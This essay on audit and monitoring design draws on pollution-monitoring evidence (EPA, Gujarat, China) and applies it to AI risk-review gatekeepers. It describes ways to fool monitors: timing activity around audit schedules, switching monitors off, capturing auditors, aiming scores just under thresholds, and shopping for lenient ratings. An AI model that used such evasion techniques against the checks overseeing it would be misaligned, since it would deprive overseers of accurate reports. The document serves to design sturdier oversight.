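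The gap was largest when a county was most at risk of breaking the annual limit, which was then 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's readings were above that level, and there was no gap when pollution was far below it. If a county's monitored days averaged 14.5 micrograms and its other days were 7% dirtier, its true average would be about 15.3, so it would break the limit while its records showed that it complied. This is only a rough illustration, because the satellite measures the whole column of air and a 7% gap there may not mean a 7% gap at ground level.

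Zou thinks local governments helped coordinate the reductions. When they expect bad air, many issue "Action Day" advisories that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which accounts for roughly 100 of the 6,232 advisories in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many jobs in wood-product manufacturing, where plants run at about 60% of capacity and so can presumably choose which days to be busy.

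The reductions on monitored days were real, and none of this required anyone to falsify a reading. A product team could do something similar if its company always audited submissions in the last week of the quarter. It could hold its most sensitive submissions until the following week, and every audited description would be accurate.

### Monitors that stop when the air is bad

An agency that operates an air pollution monitor can also switch it off. The EPA typically asks for 75% of the required readings each quarter and ignores the missing ones, in effect assuming that the air was similar on those days. Many of the agencies also forecast pollution, so they can tell in advance which days are likely to have high readings that they would prefer to miss.

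Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) started *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. The monitor stopped for 13 days in September 2013, when officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge and caused huge traffic jams nearby. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues then looked at 21 pollution alerts in the city between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days, but that share fell by about 29 percentage points on the day of an alert and the day before.

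They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day. It found a statistically significant change around alerts at 11.7% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%, so many of the flagged monitors may be false alarms. But the flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 of 86, and were more common in counties that had violated the standards.

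EPA staff suggested an innocent explanation to Mu and colleagues: agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bout of pollution. The researchers reply that such maintenance made the monitors miss the peak. That is a good reason to doubt the explanation, although an agency that timed its maintenance badly would leave the same record. Either way, the record understates pollution. Judging by nearby monitors, fine particles would have exceeded 15 micrograms on about 23% of the days the flagged monitors missed.

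### What the EPA's inspector general found

The EPA Office of Inspector General examined more recent data, from 2014 to 2020, in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). It used modelled pollution levels for 1,187 sites, based on satellite, weather and ground readings. Pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily sites were off. In a separate site-by-site test, 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7%) had significantly dirtier air when they were off, while only 17 had significantly cleaner air.

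These results show a risk that the network underreports pollution, but the inspector general says they "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The size of the gaps is also in doubt. The 9% and 4% figures come from a simple comparison that did not adjust for season or local industry, or exclude wildfires. Whether a site was running explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in pollution. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspector general.

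The two studies also differ on which schedule has the gap. Zou found one at one-in-six sites, but at one-in-three sites the gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance. The inspector general found a large gap at one-in-three sites and could reach no conclusion about one-in-six sites. The studies cover different years, which may explain some of the difference, but Zou's estimates deserve more weight because the gap Zou found disappeared in places where nobody had a reason to cheat.

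Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so a gap there would have to come from breakdowns, maintenance or shutdowns like those in Jersey City. A preliminary EPA analysis in 2022 found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing more data on high-pollution days, though the network as a whole was not. The EPA would struggle to catch such cases by hand. In its 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, it examined about 20 data points in detail. The inspector general estimates that the Bay Area agency submits 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

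The EPA stopped posting the calendar in December 2024 and now shares it only with those who need it, including state and local air agencies. This may keep the dates from some factories, but local governments, which issue the Action Day advisories, will still know them. If the cycle stays regular, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. Measuring all the time is a better solution. The share of fine-particle monitoring sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023 as agencies bought continuous monitors, which cost less per year to run than filters.

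### Filling the gaps with high values

The EPA treats missing data very differently in its Acid Rain Program, which requires power plants to hold tradable allowances for the sulphur dioxide they emit. The plants measure their emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, the operator must substitute a value for each missing hour. US federal regulations (eCFR) make that value less favourable to the operator as the monitor becomes less reliable.

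| Share of time the monitor has supplied valid data | What the operator enters for each missing hour |
|---|---|
| Just above 90%, for a gap of more than 8 hours | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average of the hours before and after the gap if that is higher |
| 80% to 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

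The eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires operators to keep a running record of this share. A plant with no earlier valid data must also enter the highest potential concentration, according to the eCFR. But the operator does not need a substitute value if a certified backup monitor supplied real readings (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

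Suppose a plant's readings average 400 parts per million, the highest in its last 720 valid hours was 600, and the most it could emit is 1,000. The operator expects a bad hour at 550. If the EPA ignored gaps, as it does for outdoor air, the operator could keep that hour out of the average by switching off the monitor. Under the Acid Rain rule, the plant would have to fill the gap with 600 if its monitor had worked 85% of the time, or with 1,000 if it had worked less than 80% of the time. Both are higher than the true 550, so the plant does better to leave the monitor on.

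This works only if the substitute is at least as high as the true value. A plant with a reliable monitor might gain by failing to record its worst hours, because the 95th percentile could be lower than its actual emissions in those hours. But every gap counts against the monitor's record and moves the plant closer to harsher substitutes, so the trick would soon stop working.

Mu and colleagues note that experts credit this approach with the programme's near-perfect compliance, although continuous measurement probably contributed too. For outdoor air, they suggest a gentler method: estimating missing values from other monitors within 20 miles. An accurate estimate would remove the gain from a shutdown without punishing an agency whose monitor had really broken. But the method would cover only about 39% of the missing values, because many monitors have no close neighbours.

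### Blank and vague answers

A risk form can follow the same principle by treating a blank as the riskiest answer the question allows. If a team didn't answer whether its friend-suggestion feature uses location history, the gatekeeper would rate the change as if it did. Teams that use location history would then gain nothing by leaving the question blank, and those that don't would have a good reason to say so. No one appears to have tested this on an AI gatekeeper, so the case for it is an inference from the pollution rules.

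The gatekeeper could assume the riskiest reading that a vague answer allows. If the team writes that the feature "uses contextual signals to improve suggestions", those signals could include location history, so the gatekeeper would assume that they do. The team could get a lower risk rating by listing the data the feature reads and stating that the list is complete.

One objection is that this would push dishonest teams to lie instead of leaving an answer blank. Some probably would, but an auditor can show that a "no" is false, unlike a blank answer.

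The rule could also be hard on honest developers who don't know what a shared software library does. They need the equivalent of the backup monitor. If access records show that the feature has no permission to read location history, the gatekeeper doesn't need to assume the worst. For questions that no record can answer, the gatekeeper could ask the team once more before raising the rating, unless the team often leaves blanks. The company should also keep the form short, or teams will fill it with cautious boilerplate.

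### A simulation of repeated audits

Many AI rules require companies to report on a system repeatedly, so an auditor has to decide which reports to check. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this choice using only synthetic data. In each of 12 rounds, a firm reports a rate, such as the share of cases in which its system works properly, and the auditor checks some of the reports against the true rate. The simulated firm follows fixed instructions and does not work out which strategy would benefit it, so the results show which tricks can defeat which audits, but not how often real companies use them.

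Burnat and Davidson tried several ways of overstating the rate by 0.05. The table shows how many rounds passed, on average, before the auditor detected the overstatement.

| Auditor's policy | Firm overstates in every round | Firm tries to be honest only when audited | Firm overstates and reports on only 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every third round | 2.0 | Never detected | Never detected |
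| Audit four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never detected | Never detected |
| Audit four random rounds, kept private | 1.3 | 2.1 (the firm has to guess) | Not tested |
| Audit every third round and require at least 500 cases | 2.0 | Never detected | 2.0 |
| Audit two set rounds, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never detected | Never detected |

Choosing the rounds at random doesn't help against a firm that knows which rounds were drawn. If the auditor keeps the draw private, the firm has to guess. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a firm that is honest in only four rounds it picks itself has a 1 in 495 chance of matching the auditor's choice exactly. The auditor caught such a firm in all 30 runs.

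A firm that misreports less often has a better chance that none of its misreports will be audited. If it overstates in only one round, there is a two-thirds chance that all four audits will miss that round. Private draws prevent the firm from timing its misreports to avoid audits, but the audit rate must still be high enough to deter an occasional misreport.

### How much evidence an audit needs

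An auditor can look at the right report and still miss the overstatement if the report covers too few cases. Any rate measured on a sample varies by chance, so Burnat and Davidson's auditor accepts a difference of up to

1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *r* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases. Suppose a team reports that its filter catches 50% of harmful posts, when the true figure is 45%. With 1,000 test posts, the auditor accepts a difference of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.03, so the overstatement of 0.05 stands out. With 100 posts the tolerance is about 0.10, and the same overstatement looks like chance. The team would need to test at least 385 posts for it to show.

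A team that wanted to exaggerate could therefore run a small test, and auditing every one of its reports would not help. The minimum of 500 cases works in the simulation because the tolerance at that size is about 0.04, and the auditor flags any smaller report without having to show that its rate is wrong. This rule can also flag honest teams whose products have too few users to supply 500 cases. An auditor could ask such a team to explain its small sample before treating the report as suspicious.

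With escalation, the simulated auditor checks the fifth and ninth rounds, but if a report differs from the truth by more than 0.04, it checks every round from then on. Against a firm that always overstates, this leaves four rounds unaudited, compared with eight under regular audits. It doesn't help against a firm that knows the two set rounds and is honest in them, because that firm never triggers the extra checks. A firm that reports on 100 cases does trigger them, but every difference remains within the tolerance. A company would probably do best to combine private draws, a minimum sample and escalation, though Burnat and Davidson did not test that combination.

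Repeated audits also produce false alarms. In a separate test, audits of honest reports that varied only by chance raised an alarm about 5% of the time, and with four audits, between 16% and 20% of honest firms set off at least one. A stricter threshold reduced this to between 4% and 7%, but regular audits then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to detect a firm that reported the most flattering of five estimates. A company that sends a team's next few changes to full review after a single alarm will probably penalise some honest teams. The simulation also assumes that the auditor knows the true rate exactly. A real auditor would often have to estimate it from another sample, and so would need more cases.

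### Publishing the rules and hiding the draw

Publishing the rules of a review lets developers check that the company treats them like everyone else, and a team that disagrees with its rating can point to the rule it thinks the gatekeeper misapplied. Published rules also help honest teams build safer products. If a team knows that storing precise locations raises its risk rating, it may decide to store only the user's city.

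The argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules can also use them to avoid scrutiny. The inspector general describes a company that obtained near-real-time pollution readings from Texas and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep readings low at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave one of the company's facilities similar access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to avoid high readings. A team that knows exactly how a gatekeeper scores each answer could similarly adjust its wording.

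But the two sides are partly arguing about different information. The EPA's air quality standards set how clean the air has to be, while the calendar showed a factory only when someone would measure it. Nobody needs the calendar to comply, so hiding it does little harm to fairness or learning. A company can therefore publish its questions, audit rate, penalties and general grounds for a high rating while keeping private which submissions it will audit. Under Burnat and Davidson's private schedule, for example, the firm knows how the auditor chooses the rounds but not which ones it chose.

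Thresholds are harder to handle, because developers need to know them but can then aim just below them. A company with a threshold of a million users could publish it and audit a larger share of the forecasts just under it.

Zou points out that random dates are awkward for air monitoring because technicians have to prepare and collect the filters, and a list of dates drawn up in advance might leak to local polluters. Software review avoids most of this difficulty because the company can randomly choose which descriptions to check after teams have submitted them. There is then no list to leak beforehand, and teams can no longer change what they wrote.

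The team can still change the product, for example by keeping the location feature switched off until the audit is over. The company should therefore audit some products at random times after launch, and auditors should begin with records from before the team knew about the audit. Last month's access logs, for instance, show what the feature was reading when the team didn't expect an audit.

Private draws can also look unfair. At an audit rate of 31%, about 3% of teams that make three submissions will be audited all three times, and some of them will suspect a grudge. If the company records each draw and lets someone outside the audit team inspect the record afterwards, those teams can find out whether they were unlucky or singled out.

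## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

An auditor who arrives unannounced can still write a false report. Boeing paid the salaries of the people who judged its designs on the regulator's behalf. In many other industries, companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

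### The old system in Gujarat

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

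Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite safeguards that were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

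### What the experiment changed

The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
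- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

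| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: rechecks | New system: auditors | New system: rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported most particle readings in a narrow band just below the limit and only 7% above it, while rechecks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system cut the overstatement to about 5 points.

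The rechecks did not cluster below the limit, as they would have if the auditors' readings had clustered there for an innocent reason, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or a regulator setting a limit that most plants could meet. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors probably found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure, so some of the invented readings made a plant look dirtier than it was.

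The improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than in the old.

### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% cut. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. However, Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of heavy pollution.

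The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. If a company rates its risks more accurately but a high rating leads only to a form letter, we should not expect its products to become safer.

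More frequent checks seem to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the study's funder, describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Plants inspected more often received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The analysis was preliminary, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

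### Why copying one part may fail

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that each change depends on the others. If a regulator only raised the fee, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If it only added rechecks, plants could still seek out lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would be of little use if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement.

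Of the new system's parts, the accuracy bonus shows the strongest hint of a separate effect. Reported pollution under the system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomize it, and they reassigned auditors at the same time, so other explanations are possible.

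Anyone who copies only one part might therefore get most of the benefit or none of it. Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the study's funder, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but four years later it was still not rechecking auditors' readings on site. Its officials read the audit reports instead, but reading a report would not expose a plausible invented number. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

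India's national rules may repeat this. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which could let some companies keep choosing their own. The government appointed an agency to run the scheme only in March 2026, and the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says application forms for auditors will be available soon.

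Some evidence suggests that random assignment can help even without the other Gujarat reforms. In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' budgets and began assigning them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns then improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors, and they were also larger when the auditor had more expertise. For an AI company, this is a reason to choose reviewers at random, but only from people who understand the kind of product under review.

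### Whether the payment itself is the problem

The same dispute has arisen over carbon offsets, where developers of forest or energy projects hire auditors to confirm that the projects reduce emissions. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports on a paper in *Science* by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who conclude that auditors cannot vouch for a project when its developer selects and pays them, because of financial incentives and unconscious bias. Verra, which runs a large carbon-credit programme and so has an interest in the answer, replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that the party seeking certification pays in almost every industry ("Who else would?") and that oversight of the auditors matters more than who pays them.

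Verra is partly right. Under Gujarat's reformed scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. An auditor gains nothing by pleasing a plant that can neither rehire it nor change its pay. But Gujarat's old system also had oversight, including certification that auditors could lose, and auditors still invented readings. Oversight probably has to include someone else repeating the measurements. An AI developer that hires outsiders to read its own risk reports creates the same conflict of interest, because it chooses and pays them.

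### How Chinese cities won over their monitors

Automated monitoring may reduce underreporting because it doesn't rely on a person with a client to please. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied Chinese cities that switched to automated air pollution monitoring. They compared readings just before and just after the day each city switched, when true pollution should not have jumped. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so the old readings had left out about a quarter of the pollution. An earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

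But city governments still ran the automated stations, and city leaders' careers depended partly on the readings. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors to bring particles down, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In response, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run almost 1,500 of them from 2016. It chose the companies by tender, paid them itself and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces, to make it harder for local officials to form close ties with them.

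In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) investigated whether cities found another way to influence these companies. Local governments also buy their own monitoring equipment and services, for example for industrial zones, and the six companies sell them. The researchers collected 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. Before the reform, a city and company in the sample had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company that ran the city's stations than for the other five.

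After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3% to 5%, depending on the measure, but satellite estimates for the area within 10 kilometres of the stations did not change. Local regulators also became less likely to penalize factories near a station for air pollution, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away.

City leaders' hope of promotion is a plausible motive for the contracts. Chinese city leaders are rarely promoted after 57, and contracts rose in cities whose party secretary was still young enough to be promoted at the national congress in 2018. Fisman and colleagues found no rise where the secretary was 58 or older. This difference is hard to explain if cities were merely buying from a company they had come to know.

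The researchers did not catch anyone falsifying a reading. Cities also chose when to sign the contracts, so something else could have changed at the same time, but reported pollution showed no downward trend beforehand, which makes a coincidence less likely. Satellite estimates are less precise than ground monitors and could miss a real improvement in the few streets around a station, although an improvement confined to those streets would also mislead the central government.

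Fisman and colleagues suggest that the central government could have barred the companies from selling to the cities they monitored, though fewer might then have bid for the work. Their results are a warning to anyone who copies Gujarat, because the cities apparently offered the companies other business even after the central government took over choosing and paying them.

### Who controls an AI gatekeeper

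No one appears to have tested these arrangements on AI gatekeepers, so applying them here is an inference. A language model does not depend on repeat business, but people choose the model, write its instructions and set the score that triggers full review. A product group that owns the gatekeeper can soften the instructions each time a high rating delays a launch, so its teams may never need to misreport. A group that answers for harm to users, such as the compliance department, would be a better owner.

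The owner should also prevent teams from shopping for a lenient rating, as plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors. Suppose a gatekeeper's ratings vary a little from run to run, and a risky change has a 20% chance of a low risk rating on each try. A team that submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one low rating. The company can prevent this by recording every attempt and letting a new rating replace an old one only if the product, or a fact about it, has changed.

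Whoever sets the threshold can undo all of this by changing one number. To detect a quiet loosening, the company could keep a fixed set of 100 old submissions and rerun them after every change to the model, instructions or threshold. If 30 used to get a high rating and only 18 do now, someone outside the product group should find out why.

A bonus for quick decisions also gives the head of risk review a reason to avoid high ratings, because they cause delays. This is true even if the head reports to a different executive from the product teams. The Gujarat experiment suggests rewarding accuracy instead. A second reviewer could repeat a random 20% of the audits without seeing the first result, and the company could reward reviewers whose findings hold up. Findings that were too harsh should count against reviewers, as well as those that were too lenient, or reviewers will protect themselves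 by calling everything risky.

It is easier to settle who should choose the cases. According to J-PAL, Gujarat's software assigns auditors to plants so that neither auditors nor regulators have any say in who audits whom. A company could have software draw both the submission and the reviewer, and prevent the product team and the gatekeeper's owner from changing the result.

The Chinese evidence suggests looking at everything the checker and the developer exchange, beyond their formal arrangement. A risk reviewer may hope for a job on the product team, or the risk department may depend on the product group for part of its budget. An outside company that runs the gatekeeper may also want to sell the developer other software. A company could forbid some of these ties, but if it forbade them all, it would lose many of the people who know its products best. It could at least record the ties and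 repeat more of the audits where such ties exist.

### Scores just below the threshold

The rechecks in Gujarat also suggest how a company could investigate a suspicious cluster of risk scores. Suppose a gatekeeper scores changes from 0 to 100 and sends those at 70 or above to full review. Of 1,000 changes, 60 score from 60 to 64, 110 score from 65 to 69, and 20 score from 70 to 74. If scores became steadily rarer as risk rose, we would expect about 40 changes to score from 65 to 69, which leaves about 70 for the company to explain.

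Some explanations are innocent. Teams may have removed a risky feature to stay under the threshold. The form may give many ordinary products the same score. Or teams may copy answers from an earlier form that passed, as auditors in Gujarat apparently wrote down a safe figure without measuring. Copying is careless, but it doesn't necessarily skew the answers in the team's favour.

Two tests help to tell these apart. In the first, reviewers who don't know the original scores re-rate a sample of the changes using the code and access records. In the second, the company moves the threshold and checks whether the cluster moves too.

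| Cause of the cluster | When reviewers score the changes again | When the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|
| Teams understate the risk | Many scores rise well above the threshold | The cluster follows it |
| Teams make their products safer | Most scores stay below the threshold | The cluster follows it |
| The form gives many products the same score | Most scores stay below the threshold | The cluster stays where it was |
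| Teams copy answers that passed before | Scores spread out in both directions | The cluster stays until teams find new answers to copy |

The second test cannot separate dishonest teams from careful ones, since both respond to the threshold. Only new scores based on the product can separate them, as the rechecks did in Gujarat. Two fair reviewers will often differ by a few points, and a change at 68 needs only two more to cross the threshold, so reviewers should also rescore some changes from the 60 to 64 group and compare how far the scores move. If the scores near the threshold rise by 15 points on average and the others by 2, the company has good reason to suspect that the descriptions understate the risk or that someone has tuned the gatekeeper to be lenient.

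A cluster of scores is stronger evidence of a problem than a smooth spread is of honesty, because a team that knows the company looks for scores of 69 can aim for 50 instead. Probably only a random audit would catch that.

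## Does leniency for owning up improve reports?

Audits are expensive, and the developer may already know what they would find. A company could save some of that expense by offering developers a lighter penalty if they correct their own reports. US environmental and aviation regulators have offered similar deals for decades. But people who can escape punishment by confessing may take less care to begin with.

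### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added confession to Becker's model of crime. Suppose a company delays a team by 40 days if it catches the team breaking a rule, and it catches 25% of teams that do. A team that breaks the rule and keeps quiet faces an average delay of 10 days (0.25 × 40). If the company delays teams that own up by less than 10 days, the team does better to report itself.

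The penalty for breaking the rule is still about as large as before. If the charge is 9.5 days, a team that would gain 6 days still obeys the rule, and a team that would gain 15 days still breaks it. Only teams that would gain between 9.5 and 10 days behave differently, and the company can narrow that range by moving the charge closer to 10.

The company saves effort because it doesn't have to examine the teams that confess. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 teams break the rule, and an examination always reveals it. Without confessions, the company must examine 250 teams to catch a quarter of the offenders. If all 200 confess, it can examine a quarter of the other 800, or 200 teams, and a team that kept quiet would still face a one-in-four chance of being caught.

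The calculation assumes that teams are risk-neutral, so they consider a certain loss of 10 days as bad as a 25% chance of losing 40. A risk-averse team would accept a penalty somewhat above 10 days to avoid the gamble. But a team that has hidden the evidence well faces less than a 25% chance of exposure, so it would own up only for a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some offenders stay silent. Others underestimate the odds of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule, and in practice the discount for owning up is often too small.

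Confessions also save little work when the checker has to watch everyone anyway. Police would still have to stand at the roadside if a few drivers admitted to speeding. A gatekeeper that automatically compares every description with the code is in much the same position. Confessions would probably help it most with answers that no record can confirm.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA has run a scheme like this, the Audit Policy, since 1995. The agency's civil penalties generally include one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the firm gained by not complying. A firm that reports its own violation can avoid the whole gravity part, though the EPA may still collect the gain. The EPA also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution if the firm meets the relevant conditions.

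The EPA sets nine conditions for the full reduction. The firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days of discovery and before the agency would probably have learned of it anyway. It usually has 60 days to correct the violation, and must cooperate and prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty.

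The reporting deadline was originally 10 days, but 53 of the first 274 disclosures missed it, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The EPA extended the deadline in 2000. The policy is still in force, and firms now make most civil disclosures through an online portal that processes them automatically. Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

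### What happened after plants reported themselves

The main evidence on whether these confessions are meaningful comes from plants covered by the US Clean Air Act. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper by Toffel and Short (2008), matched 688 plants that had reported themselves with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The full sample included 19,986 plants.

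After a plant reported itself, its accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% compared with matched plants, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections of the self-reporting plants fell by 17%.

Plants with clean recent records accounted for most of this. Both their releases and their inspections fell by 23%. At plants with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by only 7%, which could be chance, and there was no sign that regulators inspected them less often. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that self-reporting firms improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement was warranted.

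The EPA had not promised these plants fewer inspections. One of its inspectors told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that had reported itself, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a firm that makes one mistake is probably making others.

The plants chose whether to report themselves, and some may have reported because a new manager was already improving things. They also reported their own accidental releases, so part of the fall in releases could be a fall in reporting. The study did not compare plants that were offered leniency with plants that were not. It is therefore better evidence that a confession helps to identify a careful plant than that leniency made the plant careful.

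### Confessing to trifles

A firm might report small violations to look cooperative while hiding large ones. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found by its usual methods. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that were caught. It also found that companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting rules than serious emissions.

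Part of this pattern is innocent, because the policy excludes the most harmful violations and a firm's own auditors may find a missing form more easily than a leak. Missing forms can also matter, since a fire crew entering a building needs to know about any acid stored there. But the pattern suggests that leniency prompts firms to report few of the worst violations.

Admitting a minor breach does harm only if it protects a team that is hiding a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a fuller version of their model, where people who admit to a lesser offence still face some checks. Suppose a team loses 10 days for admitting a serious breach, 4 days for admitting a minor one, and 40 days in total if it is caught lying. The company should then examine 25% of the teams that admit nothing, about 17% of those that admit a minor breach and none of those that admit a serious one. A team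 that hides a serious breach behind a minor one loses 4 days and has a one-in-six chance of losing another 36. Its expected loss is 10 days, the same as if it had admitted the serious breach.

### Leniency and care beforehand

If the penalty for owning up is too small, teams can gain by breaking the rule and then confessing. With a 2-day penalty, any team that would gain more than 2 days by breaking the rule could profit this way. Keeping the penalty for confessing close to the expected penalty for silence removes this incentive. The EPA's power to take back a firm's gains serves a similar purpose, as does its refusal to offer repeat offenders reduced penalties.

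Some evidence suggests that the size of the penalty reduction matters. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarises a study of manufacturing firms in which reducing penalties for self-reporting lowered both pollution and inspections, while granting immunity generally raised both. This is roughly what the theory predicts, and it supports reducing penalties rather than granting immunity.

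### When reports are used against the reporter

Firms stop looking for problems if what they find will be used to punish them. In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its Colorado operations and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. State regulators then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions that, according to Pfaff and colleagues, they would never have known about without the audit. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept such audits out of court, protected firms from penalties for what they disclosed, or both. The EPA opposed the broader state laws, but it promises not to routinely ask for firms' audit reports.

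US aviation goes further by having one agency collect reports and another punish violations. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA wanted a way to share such warnings. It asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System because it recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

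The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers pilots limited immunity for reporting their own violations. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within 10 days avoids a fine or a suspended licence only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record for five years. Even then, the FAA can find that a violation occurred.

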